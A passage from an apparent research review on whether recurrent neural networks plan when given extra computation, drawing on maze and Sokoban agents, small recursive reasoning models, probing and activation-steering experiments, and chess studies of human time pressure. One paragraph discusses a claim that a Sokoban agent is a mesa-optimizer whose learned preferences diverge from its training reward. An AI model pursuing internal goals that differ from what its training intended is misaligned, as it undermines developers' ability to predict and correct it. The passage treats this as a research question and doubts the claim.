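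The DRC networks already have something like both remedies. They receive the observation again at every tick, and in training they have to choose each move well from a hidden state produced by an arbitrary number of earlier ticks. Their designers did not intend this as training for longer computation, but it is a reason to expect extra ticks to help whether or not the networks plan.

### Wiping the state and moving the goal

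Bansal and colleagues also replaced the state of maze networks with zeros after they had solved a 13 × 13 maze. A network with both remedies solved the maze again in about 22 iterations on average, the same number as without the wipe. When given the picture of one maze and the state it had reached after 50 iterations on another, it solved the pictured maze in about 29 iterations. Networks without recall failed both tests completely.

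In another test, they moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start after 50 iterations, and the network corrected its route within a few more iterations. This correction could come from replanning or from dead-end filling, the rule from the hand-worked maze that erases cells with only one open neighbour. Once the goal has moved, the old end of the route is a dead end, so the rule erases it, then the next cell, and stops at the new goal.

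The prefix-sum networks also corrected their output when the researchers flipped one input bit after the networks had finished. Correction took longer when the flipped bit was earlier, because earlier bits affect more of the output. The ability to revise an answer when the problem changes is therefore no better evidence of planning than the gain from more iterations.

Plain dead-end filling never reopens a cell it has filled, so it would usually get stuck if its state were swapped for another maze's solution. The network recovers from this swap, so its update rule must repeatedly check the state against the picture and be able to undo what the state already contains.

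### The same end state from any start

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) proposed that path independence lets a network benefit from extra iterations. A path-independent network ends up in the same state, or the same repeating cycle of states, for a given problem wherever it starts.

Two simple rules show the difference. Repeatedly replacing *x* with x + 1 gives a number that depends on the starting value and the number of steps. Repeatedly replacing *x* with (x + 1)/2 moves the value towards 1 from any start. From 9 the values run 5, 3, 2, 1.5, and from −7 they run −3, −1, 0, 0.5. Under the second rule, extra steps bring the value closer to 1, and too many steps do no harm.

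They studied equilibrium models, networks that try to reach a state z\* satisfying

z\* = f(x, z\*),

where *x* is the problem and *f* the repeated update, so that another iteration leaves the state unchanged. To measure path independence, they ran a network on a problem, ran it again from the end state of a different problem, and compared the two results. A score of 1 means that the two end states point in the same direction. One maze network scored 1.00 and solved all its 13 × 13 mazes. Another scored 0.32 and solved 87%. When the researchers searched for starting states that would mislead the networks, the first still solved everything and the second solved nothing.

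Across many networks, the path-independence score correlated strongly with accuracy at high numbers of iterations. To test whether path independence causes the improvement, the group retrained 12 prefix-sum networks, starting half of each training batch from random noise. The score and the accuracy both rose. A training penalty that made the end states depend on the start lowered both. The penalty could have harmed the networks in other ways, but the two interventions together are fairly good evidence that path independence improves accuracy.

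Both planners and other systems can be path independent. Value iteration, the planning method behind value spreading, arrives at the same values from any initial guess if it discounts later rewards. A good prefix-sum network also reaches the same answer from any starting point, and Anil and colleagues found the same correlation in networks that classify blurred pictures of digits. A simulation of the future is not path independent. They give the example of a weather simulation, which moves on to later days if it runs for longer but does not predict a given day any better. A network that only ran a model forward would therefore lack the property that best predicts a gain, and would need a further procedure for comparing and storing results before extra time could help it.

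### Where the maze solvers fail

The earlier maze experiments made problems harder only by making them bigger. Knutson and colleagues also varied other features, using the same network from Bansal and colleagues that they had compared with dead-end filling. Every training maze had started in a dead end. When the start could have several open neighbours, the network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and an equilibrium model's fell from 100% to 94%. More iterations did not help. Dead-end filling would have solved these mazes, so the network has learned only an approximation of it.

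The network's failure on mazes with loops was more informative. A loop offers two ways round, so finding the best route requires comparing them. The network left the entire loop in its answer, as dead-end filling does, and running it for more than 30 iterations did not remove it. This is good evidence that the network doesn't compare routes by length. Its training mazes had no loops, though, so the result doesn't show whether such a network could learn to compare them.

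The researchers retrained networks on mazes with a few walls opened at random to make loops. Overall accuracy jumped, even when each wall had only a 1% chance of being opened. But the retrained networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify.

Bansal and colleagues saw the changes to the state shrink and inferred that it converges to a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues ran the same network for 3,400 iterations and analysed the last 400. In most mazes, the state kept alternating between two points. It settled on one point in 15 of 100 mazes of size 9 × 9, and in none of the larger mazes they tabulated. The answer could stay correct while the state alternated, because different internal states can produce the same output. The equilibrium model always settled, but it made more mistakes on large mazes. So a hidden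 state that is still changing, for instance in a Sokoban agent, does not show that the network is still working on the problem.

### Small recursive reasoning models

Similar designs drew wide attention in 2025 as compact reasoning systems. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient, describes a network with 27 million weights that learns from about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle. One module updates a fast state several times, then another updates a slow state once. An outer loop repeats this up to 16 times, each time starting from the state the previous round ended with. The test problems were hard Sudokus, shortest routes through 30 × 30 mazes, and ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solver must infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another.

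ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested which parts of the model account for its performance in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, against the reported 41% on a public set. The two-speed hierarchy contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five points. The outer loop mattered far more, as allowing one refinement instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and going from one loop to eight doubled it.

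Those figures come from networks trained with different numbers of loops. ARC Prize also trained one network with 16 loops and varied only the number at test time, which is equivalent to the thinking-time test. Extra loops made much less difference in this comparison. Tested with a single loop, this network scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single loop. As with MuZero, training had already put most of the benefit into the weights, so the thinking-time test would detect little of the process that made the model good.

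Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with at most 7 million weights. It holds a proposed answer and a scratch state, and uses each to improve the other. Accuracy rose from 55% to 87% on the hard Sudokus and from 75% to 85% on the mazes. The original model's training calculated weight updates from only the last two of its six internal steps. This assumes the state has settled by then, which Jolicoeur-Martineau argued is unlikely. Calculating the updates from the full cycle instead raised the new model's Sudoku accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%.

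*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for the thinking-time test by running the original model for all 16 rounds. On Sudoku, the model's number of wrong cells fell steadily, while a single-pass transformer stayed above 30 out of 81. On mazes, the model's answer mostly settled after the first round. Judged by its gains, this network would seem to plan on Sudoku but not on mazes. The maze answers probably settle early because each cell in a transformer can draw directly on every other cell, so one round may be enough for most routes.

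Writing a digit could count as an action, and the model might try digits and look for contradictions. Rodrigues and Kang could read from its state, with about 88% accuracy, whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule. But deleting the directions that carried this information did no more damage than deleting random ones, so they found no sign that the model relies on it. They describe the model as refining one solution step by step. They also report that Ren and Liu had earlier called it a structured guesser and improved its Sudoku score by letting an ensemble vote. If Ren and Liu are right, some of the gain from extra computation comes from extra attempts.

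### Is the update rule a model of movement?

The prefix-sum and Sudoku networks are good examples of gaining from more iterations without a model of actions. The maze networks are a more debatable example, because the rule that updates a maze must account for where a player can go.

The weights of a maze network arguably contain a model of actions. The network has to link cells that share a side but not cells that touch only at a corner. If players could move diagonally, the correct routes would differ and training would produce different weights. The weights therefore encode a fact about what moves do, and the network applies it correctly in mazes thousands of times larger than any it trained on.

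The case against is that the maze network has no actions to choose from, so it has none whose effects it could predict. It learned only from pictures of mazes and their routes. It needs to know which cells are neighbours, but a drawing program needs the same knowledge to fill a region with colour. (The Sokoban network's kernels are a stronger candidate because they distinguish the directions of moves.)

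On the generous reading, even a network that computes prefix sums has a model. We can treat each 1 in the string as a press of a light switch and each 0 as leaving it alone. The network's update then tracks whether the light is on, so by the same reasoning it contains a model of the switch. Almost every iterative program would then have a model, and having one would no longer distinguish planners from other programs.

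A maze offers a choice of routes, whereas nobody chooses the bits in a string, and a defender of the view that the maze network plans can point to this difference. But the argument then depends on whether the network compares outcomes, not on whether it predicts them, and the network that left loops in its answers apparently does not compare them. It seems most reasonable to say that its weights encode a rule of movement but that it does not plan.

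### Controls that would separate the cases

The most useful experiment would change the movement rules but keep the maze the same. A mark at the edge of the picture could indicate whether the player moves one cell at a time or slides until it hits a wall, as on ice, so the correct routes would differ. After training the network on small mazes of both kinds, the experimenter would measure how much extra iterations help on larger mazes under each rule. A network that refines the picture without regard to the rule would draw the same route under both rules.

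Success alone would not be conclusive, because the network could learn two unrelated refinement rules and use the mark to switch between them. To test for this, the experimenter could teach sliding and one-way passages in separate mazes and combine them only at test time. A network that computes where each move ends should do much better on the combined mazes than one that learned a separate rule for each mark. Adding another mark with no meaning would show how much accuracy falls just because the picture is unfamiliar. Failure would be weaker evidence than success, since a network may have a model of one set of rules fixed in its weights and be unable to adapt to another.

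An experimenter could test whether the network compares routes by training it on mazes with loops whose arms differ in length, then recording whether it settles on the shorter arm more often as the iterations increase. This would distinguish value spreading, which would pass the test, from dead-end filling, which would fail.

The Sokoban experiments lack a control network that has no actions to predict. An experimenter could train a DRC(3,3) on the same Boxoban boards to answer a question unrelated to moves, such as whether the number of walls above and to the left of each square is odd, and then give it thinking steps on harder boards. If this network gained about five points, that would show that the architecture can produce a gain of that size without planning.

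The result would also replace one of the invented figures in the earlier calculation, which assumed that half of all non-planners gained. If 90% of non-planners with this architecture gained, and 80% of planners did, a gain would lower a reader's probability that the agent plans from 30% to about 28%. The networks trained with progressive loss would suggest a rate that high, but they are a biased sample because researchers designed them to improve with every iteration. The Sokoban agents trained only on reward, so their rate may well be lower.

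## What happens inside the network during the extra steps

Success rates can't show whether the Sokoban agents predict the effects of their pushes or only refine their representation of the board. To learn which, researchers have read the network's activations during the extra steps, changed them to see whether the agents play differently, and traced the weights that produce them.

### What the probes read

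Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans in Sokoban would keep track, for each square, of the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it and the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Either value is "never" if that won't happen. For example, if the agent is going to push a box two squares right and then one square up onto a target, the box-push values are right, right and up for the squares the box leaves, and "never" for the target.

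The correct values depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers filled them in after each episode. They trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Reading a 3 × 3 patch of the cell state was barely better than reading a single square, so the network seems to store what will happen on a square at the matching position in its memory. The decoded values, drawn as arrows, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The box routes contained far fewer mistakes than the player's walking routes, and the mistakes almost always disappeared later in the episode.

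In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own DRC(3,3). They used hard levels and excluded the first five moves of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%, and the probe for the player's directions scored 72.3%. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. On the smaller DRC(1,1), the box probe scored 72.3% on medium levels and was worse at predicting distant moves, which fits that network's weaker play.

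### The plan over fifteen extra ticks

To see how a forced wait affects these plans, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. The probes' macro F1 score rose over the ticks for both kinds of direction in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the plan also gets longer during a wait, measured by the number of squares in the chains of pushes that start at boxes.

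A higher score means the decoded plan better matches what the agent later does. The rising score is good evidence for the computation claim, but it doesn't show that the plans get better, because an agent that settled on a hopeless route and stuck to it would score as well as one that found a good route.

Bush and colleagues built a set of levels by hand that comes closer to showing that. The player starts next to a box, which is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, so the level is lost. The agent has to push the box out of the way first.

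The researchers made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them:

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

The agent needed one more step for every four squares of corridor. Because these versions differ only in corridor length, this is cleaner evidence than the link between thinking time and solution length on ordinary levels, where many things vary at once. The probes also show that the time goes into extending the planned route through the corridor. In the longest corridors, the decoded plan at first has the player step into the box and push it onto the target. Over the following ticks, the player's planned route grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reaches the entrance,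 the plan changes, and the player pushes the box aside.

Value spreading in a maze also grows a route backwards from the goal, and a network could do this without comparing any actions. The change of plan at the entrance is harder to explain by value spreading, because the network has to treat a box on that square as an obstacle to a route that the player hasn't yet walked. A learned rule could still produce the change, such as never pushing a box onto a square that the walking route crosses. But that rule depends on where the push would put the box, so the network would still be making a prediction, even if only of one fact about one square.

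Bush and colleagues found that copies of the agent with more decodable plans gained more from waiting. They also found that this gain appeared at about the same point in training as the ability to improve a plan during a wait. The timing fits the proposed mechanism more closely than the correlation does, but neither finding rules out a common cause.

### Writing a plan into the network

To test whether the agent acts on the plans that the probes decode, Bush and colleagues altered those plans. They took a probe's 32 weights for a given answer and added them to the cell state at a square, which makes the probe more likely to decode that answer there. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. To intervene, they added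 the weights for "never" at the squares of the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random weights scaled to a similar size.

| Layer changed | Player's path: probe weights | Player's path: random weights | Box route: probe weights | Box route: random weights |
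|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights diverted the agent surprisingly often. Their success rate varied between the five sets the researchers tried, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the player's path. In a level with only two routes, almost any strong disturbance on one may send the agent down the other. The evidence is therefore weakest for box routes in the first layer and strongest for those in the third, where random weights almost never worked.

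Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024. They intervened on hard Boxoban levels, which have many possible routes, and changed the activations as little as possible:

h_new = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the list of activations at a square, p is the probe's weights for the chosen direction, and p·h is the probe's score for that direction. The formula gives the smallest change to h that raises the score to α. The intervention also sets the scores of the other answers to zero. Across 24,000 cases, the agent pushed the box in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. The same method applied to the player's direction worked only 7.1% of the time, so the agent's moves seem to follow mainly from its plan for the boxes.

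The researchers noticed that the box intervention seemed to fail when the push would have led to an obvious dead end, such as a box stuck against a wall. They therefore also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which raised the figure from an average of 49.3% to 82.5%. This rise is weaker support for their explanation than it looks, because three independent attempts that each succeed 49.3% of the time would produce at least one success 87% of the time. For the player's direction, the figure rose from 7.1% to 20.7%, close to the 19.8% that independent attempts would give. The 49.3% average better indicates how firmly the represented plan controls the moves.

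When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually went back to a better plan. In one nearly empty level, they steered a box along a roundabout route for four steps, and from the fifth step the agent took a shorter one. The network evidently keeps revising its plan from the current board rather than simply carrying out whatever its memory contains.

The experiment that bears most directly on the thinking-time test used another 200 levels with a corridor that the player could block. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. Bush and colleagues then wrote a single planned step into the agent's memory, in which the player walks through the corridor's entrance, without giving it extra time. The agent now solved levels that it had failed without thinking steps. The added step involved only the player, so the network had to work out from the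 player's route that the box should go elsewhere. Writing in the sideways push of the box also worked.

In layer 2, the player's step was highly effective, but the box's push was no more effective than random weights. In layer 3, the box's push was much more effective than the player's step. The researchers infer that the network detects conflicts between the two routes either in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3.

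On these levels, the experimenters could replace the extra time with the plan it normally produces. This rules out most other explanations for the gain there, such as better general features of the picture. It doesn't show how the network arrives at the plan. The levels also all contain the same trap, so other things may matter on ordinary medium levels.

### How the network builds a route

In a 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the plan forms and found that the probes had been more complicated than necessary, because individual channels already represent directions of movement. They classed 59 of the three layers' 96 output channels as path channels, of which 20 concern boxes, 10 concern the player and 29 combine several directions. If a "right" channel for boxes has a high value at a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Of the other 37 channels, eight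 mainly mark targets, eight pass on the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. The direction for the second box stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed and then moves to a short-term one.

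A route forms in five steps, which overlap in time:

1. **Starting.** Kernels that read the board place positive values in the path channels near boxes, near the player and near targets. These are the first few squares of possible routes.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen these pieces one square at a time. They run forwards from a box and backwards from a target. A separate and weaker set of kernels passes activation from one direction's channel to another's, which makes a turn. Because straight extension is stronger, a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight on.
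3. **Stopping.** Walls, targets and boxes add negative values that cancel activation spilling onto them, so that a route doesn't run past its end.
4. **Pruning.** If a route runs into a wall, the negative value there travels back along the route through the same extension kernels and weakens it.
5. **Competing.** Where several directions are active on one square, the short-term channels suppress each other, and the strongest one survives.

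The researchers show an example of pruning on a 20 × 20 level. A route growing backwards from the target reaches a junction where it can continue upwards or turn left. It continues upwards because straight extension is stronger, then turns right and hits a wall. A negative value spreads back from the wall towards the junction, the left-hand branch takes over, and this branch meets the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the wrong route and drew it straight through the wall. In similar moments from 512 levels, the same change prevented pruning in 85.1% of cases when applied to long-term channels and 48.9% when applied to short-term channels, whose negative values also have other functions.

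The pruning step closely resembles dead-end filling in a maze. The extension step is closer to value spreading, with kernels specific to directions of movement. So the network seems to have learned something like both rules, using one to propose routes and the other to remove those that fail.

To check that the path channels matter, the researchers erased the values these channels carried over from earlier ticks and recomputed them from the observation alone. On medium levels, the solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the 37 other channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. (The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or shares of the original 76.6% solve rate, so the first fall could leave 19% or about 32%.)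 Thinking steps build up the same kind of carried-over information before the first move, which is a good reason to expect them to help.

The path channels also gave better control over the agent than the probes did. Success again meant that at least one alternative direction worked. Changing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the box probe, and changing the player channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the player probe. The researchers conclude that the probes also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

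### Why more time didn't solve the long corridors

The path channels also help explain why the FAR AI network failed on large zig-zag levels however long it waited. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activation weakens as a route gets longer. On a 40 × 40 board, the network couldn't extend a plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training on 10 × 10 boards had made the kernels strong enough only for short distances, and extra steps don't strengthen them.

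If that diagnosis is right, strengthening the kernels should let the network solve larger levels without retraining. The researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and an enlarged version of the junction level up to 40 × 40. (The main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but the more detailed appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.) On much larger boards, the plans faded again.

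The researchers used their account of the mechanism to choose a change that worked, which is some of the best evidence that the account is correct. Multiplying all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. The result also shows that a network can have a usable procedure for finding routes but gain nothing from extra time, because the procedure is too weak for the distance.

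The same structures appeared in four more copies of DRC(3,3) that the group trained from different random starting points. The competition between channels formed about 19 million steps into the two billion steps of training. All five networks have the same design and were trained on the same game, so other networks may have learned something different.

### Does the network search?

The researchers agree that the network represents a plan and acts on it, but disagree about whether it chooses that plan by search, which requires comparing the predicted outcomes of several candidate plans.

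Bush and colleagues believe that the network evaluates its plans, and they describe the procedure as bidirectional search on several routes in parallel. Their evidence for evaluation is mainly that the decoded plans improve. In one level, the plan first sends a box down a corridor by the shortest route, where it would block the player's way to another box. A few ticks later, the plan uses a longer route. In another level, the plan sends two boxes to the same target, then switches one to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the plan changed to go round it. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not in others.

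These are hand-built examples, five for each pattern, and the researchers don't count how often such changes happen. Going round a new wall is also weak evidence of evaluation, because the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues corrected their routes when the goal moved, even though those networks had no actions to choose between. The example of the corridor that a box would block is better evidence, because the short route is open and fails only because of how it affects the player's other paths.

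In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network compares the values of different plans. They trained probes to read the network's own estimate of its future reward. A probe that read the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that estimate, probably by in effect counting the squares the player was going to step on. Probes that read single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%, but the researchers saw no sign in them of separate values for different plans. They also found no evidence that the network represents several plans at once. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search explicitly. Low confidence seems right, since linear probes and visual inspection could easily miss a comparison that takes an unfamiliar form.

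Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) studied a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the kernels through which the two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active. So the network can represent candidate routes side by side, and it has a way of choosing between them.

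The researchers compare the strength of a route to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to, but one of their own experiments counts against this reading. They placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, although every move has a penalty of 0.1. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two squares short, the network chose the shorter one. The routes therefore compete in something like a race, won by whichever route connects first or most strongly. Short routes usually win because they take fewer ticks to complete, so the network normally chooses the same route it would choose by comparing lengths.

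The race and the pruning of routes that can't work are both weak forms of evaluation, but neither requires the network to estimate how good the position would be after following a route. The researchers nevertheless present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They point out that its learned preferences differ from its training reward, because the strength of a route doesn't reflect the penalty per move. That argument depends on treating strength as a measure of value, and the race makes this doubtful.

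The evidence for prediction is stronger than the evidence for evaluation, because the extension kernels encode where each move leads. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore call them part of a learned transition model. But the network represents its routes all at once on the current board, and the researchers don't describe it stepping through a series of future boards. They also say they can't explain how or when the agent switches between boxes, or why small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change its choice. The mechanism therefore explains the order in which the agent places the boxes less well than the rest of its behaviour, even though that order was the best behavioural sign of planning.

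Whether the DRC network plans depends on the definition of planning. Under the traditional one, it probably doesn't, because it has fragments of a model spread through its kernels and no separate procedure that runs them forward. The behavioural definition ignores mechanism, so these findings don't affect whether the network meets it. Under Bush and colleagues' definition, there is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates them is enough only if discarding routes that can't work counts as evaluation.

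Search remains unproven. The network generates candidates and selects one, but nobody has shown that it selects by predicted outcome.

### Networks that can't take extra steps

Taufeeque and colleagues also applied their box probe to the Sokoban ResNet, which has no memory between moves. A probe that read all the ResNet's layers had an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for the DRC network, although they tested the ResNet on medium levels and the DRC on hard ones. The ResNet probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy.

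Probes on single layers of the ResNet showed its plan improving through the early and middle layers, up to an F1 score of 63.9%. A probe on all the layers did much better, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. The plan did not improve from one move to the next, which is expected because the network starts from scratch at each move. The ResNet's successive layers therefore seem to do what successive ticks do in the DRC. This would help explain why the two networks performed so similarly on hard levels once they matched on easy ones. Interventions like those on the DRC would be needed to show that the ResNet's moves depend on its plan.

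Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, combines a neural network of fixed depth with a tree search that its programmers wrote. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search and found evidence that it looks ahead within a single pass. Bush and colleagues note that Jenner and colleagues didn't investigate whether the network has a wider capacity to plan. Looking ahead is a weaker property than planning, since a network can represent a likely continuation of a game without having compared it with others.

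The whole engine would probably play better with more time, as AlphaZero does. But that gain would come from the tree search, whether or not the network looks ahead.

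## Thinking time in human players

Psychologists varied people's thinking time in chess long before anyone ran similar tests on neural networks. They assumed that chess players can plan, and asked how much a strong player's skill depends on it. Skill might come mainly from recognition, in which a familiar arrangement of pieces brings a good move to mind, or from calculation, in which the player works through possible moves and replies. Recognition is fast and calculation is slow, so cutting thinking time should reduce calculation much more than recognition. If expert skill is mostly recognition, experts should play almost as well with less time.

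In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet traces the recognition view to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. In 1946, de Groot reported that world-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts, but found the promising ones much sooner. He judged that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon developed this into a theory that players learn to recognise small groups of pieces, called chunks, that suggest moves. Dennis Holding argued instead that chess skill rests on search, general knowledge and evaluation.

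### A champion playing several games at once

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied Garry Kasparov's matches against national teams, in which he played four to eight strong opponents at once. If he divided his attention evenly, he had a quarter to an eighth of his usual time for each game. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, give his rating as 2646 in these matches and 2750 in ordinary play. Gobet and Simon called the difference slight and concluded that recognition matters more than looking ahead.

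A gap of 104 rating points would have made Kasparov in a hurry a clear underdog against Kasparov with more time to think. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) pointed out in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* that losing 104 points would have moved him from first in the world to about tenth at the time, and to about sixtieth by the time they were writing.

The two sides accepted the same figure for the drop in rating but disagreed about whether it was large. Neither had predicted how far the rating of a player who relied on calculation should fall. The figure is also uncertain because it comes from one player, Kasparov. When Gobet and Simon later added four more matches, his median rating was 2682, and the middle half of his match results spanned about 200 points, roughly twice the drop.

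### Errors in fast and slow games

Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared rapid and slow games between the same group of top grandmasters. The rapid games came from six editions of a tournament in Monaco and were played at less than 30 seconds per move, while the slow games were played at about three minutes per move. They used a chess program to find blunders, defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's best choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones. In blindfold games, played at about the rapid speed, they made 7.63, which was not reliably different from the rapid figure.

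Chabris and Hearst called the loss from faster play "definite and substantial" and took it as evidence against the view that recognition matters more than search. Gobet took the same figures as support for recognition. He argued that the players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5% more blunders, or about two extra in every 1,000 moves. He would have expected a much larger rise if search were the key to their skill and they examined positions in proportion to the time they had.

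Gobet's expectation is doubtful, because the number of positions grows exponentially with depth. A player who considers three moves at every turn must examine six times as many positions to look 1.6 turns further ahead, counting each side's turn separately. With a sixth of the time, even a player who relied entirely on calculation would therefore lose less than one full move of depth, and might blunder only moderately more often. But the rise in blunders doesn't refute the recognition theory. Chase and Simon held that players recognise patterns at every step of a search, so their theory also predicts worse play with less time.

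Gobet also complained that nobody could call the loss large or small without knowing how often weaker players blunder. Vidulich and Tsang provide another way to judge its size, the difference between winning and losing. They studied 20 grandmasters at tournaments in Wijk aan Zee in 1998 and 1999, where the same pairs played both slow games, at three minutes per move, and blitz, at 7.5 seconds per move. For 104 pairs of games, they measured in pawns how far each move fell short of a chess program's best choice.

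| | Slow games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of an error | 0.98 pawns | 1.45 pawns |
| Average loss per move, all players | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Average loss per move, winners | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Average loss per move, losers | 0.39 | 0.57 |

By this measure, the average grandmaster at blitz played about as badly as a grandmaster who was losing a slow game. Of the 20 players, 18 did worse at blitz. This is good evidence that time matters a great deal at the highest level, though blitz cut the time about 24-fold, a far larger cut than in Monaco.

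Vidulich and Tsang then looked at 11 world championship matches, where each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. The players spent over six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20 and less than two minutes on moves 36 to 40. Their errors grew as the deadline approached and fell sharply just after it, when they had time again.

Within a game, though, moves that took less than a minute were usually better than slower ones, except in the last five moves before the deadline, when they were worse. Players probably think longer about difficult positions, so the correlation between time and quality doesn't show that thinking harms play. Clock times are also an imperfect measure of thinking, because a player can calculate during the opponent's turn and then reply at once. Forcing a Sokoban agent to wait avoids both problems.

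### How well blitz results track slow skill

*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) tests whether recognition accounts for most of the variation in skill between players. If it does, the players who are best at slow chess should also be best at blitz, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. In three samples of blitz games, players' blitz rank accounted for 64% to 81% of the variance in their rank by ordinary rating (correlations of 0.8 to 0.9). Burns concluded that differences in skill depend largely on fast processes.

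Van Harreveld and colleagues compared games at several speeds on an online chess server and in world championship matches. In both, rating differences predicted the result less well as the time limits got tighter. They concluded that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

These findings don't contradict each other, since a high correlation can still fall as games get faster. But both inferences have gaps. Blitz results would correlate strongly with slow ones even if skill were entirely a matter of calculation, as long as better players calculated faster. Hurried players may also make more careless mistakes, which would make results harder to predict whatever gives the stronger player an advantage.

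Burns's argument also assumes that blitz leaves little time to calculate. Chang and Lane questioned this assumption in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016). According to Vidulich and Tsang's review, they compared players rated 1600–1699 with players rated 2300–2397 and found that both groups, especially the stronger one, spent considerable time on selected moves. The stronger players also blundered less, and their blunders tended to come in positions requiring deeper calculation. Blitz players still seem to calculate, but they save it for certain moves.

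The difficulty of the positions also matters. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players unusually complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper and faster and examined more positions. Strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier studies. De Groot's finding that the best players hardly search more than others may therefore reflect the positions he used and the expertise of even his weaker players. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports Campitelli and Gobet's conclusion that experts adapt their search to the task, relying mostly on recognition when positions are simple or time is short. If so, the balance between recognition and calculation varies with the position and the clock, and no single figure for how much time pressure weakens play can establish that balance.

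### Estimating how far people plan

To find out what players do with their thinking time, researchers began to model their moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) used a version of four-in-a-row played on a grid of four rows and nine columns. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to line up four wins. The game requires thinking several moves ahead but is simple enough for a computer model to imitate a person's choices. The model scores positions by rules of thumb, searches through a tree of possible moves, and sometimes overlooks things. Researchers adjust its settings until its moves match one person's as closely as possible, then use the depth of its search to estimate how far ahead that person plans.

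*Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) summarises evidence that estimated planning depth increased with expertise. It also reports that when van Opheusden and colleagues gave players different time limits per move, those with more time planned deeper but did not play better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

In this experiment, a thinking-time test based on wins alone would have found no gain, although people had spent the extra time planning. The fitted model could detect the planning because it estimates depth and oversights separately, while a win rate combines their effects. However, its estimates depend on how well the model describes human play. If someone judged positions better than the model's rules of thumb allow, the model might need a greater search depth to match their moves, and the researcher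 would mistake better judgement for deeper planning.

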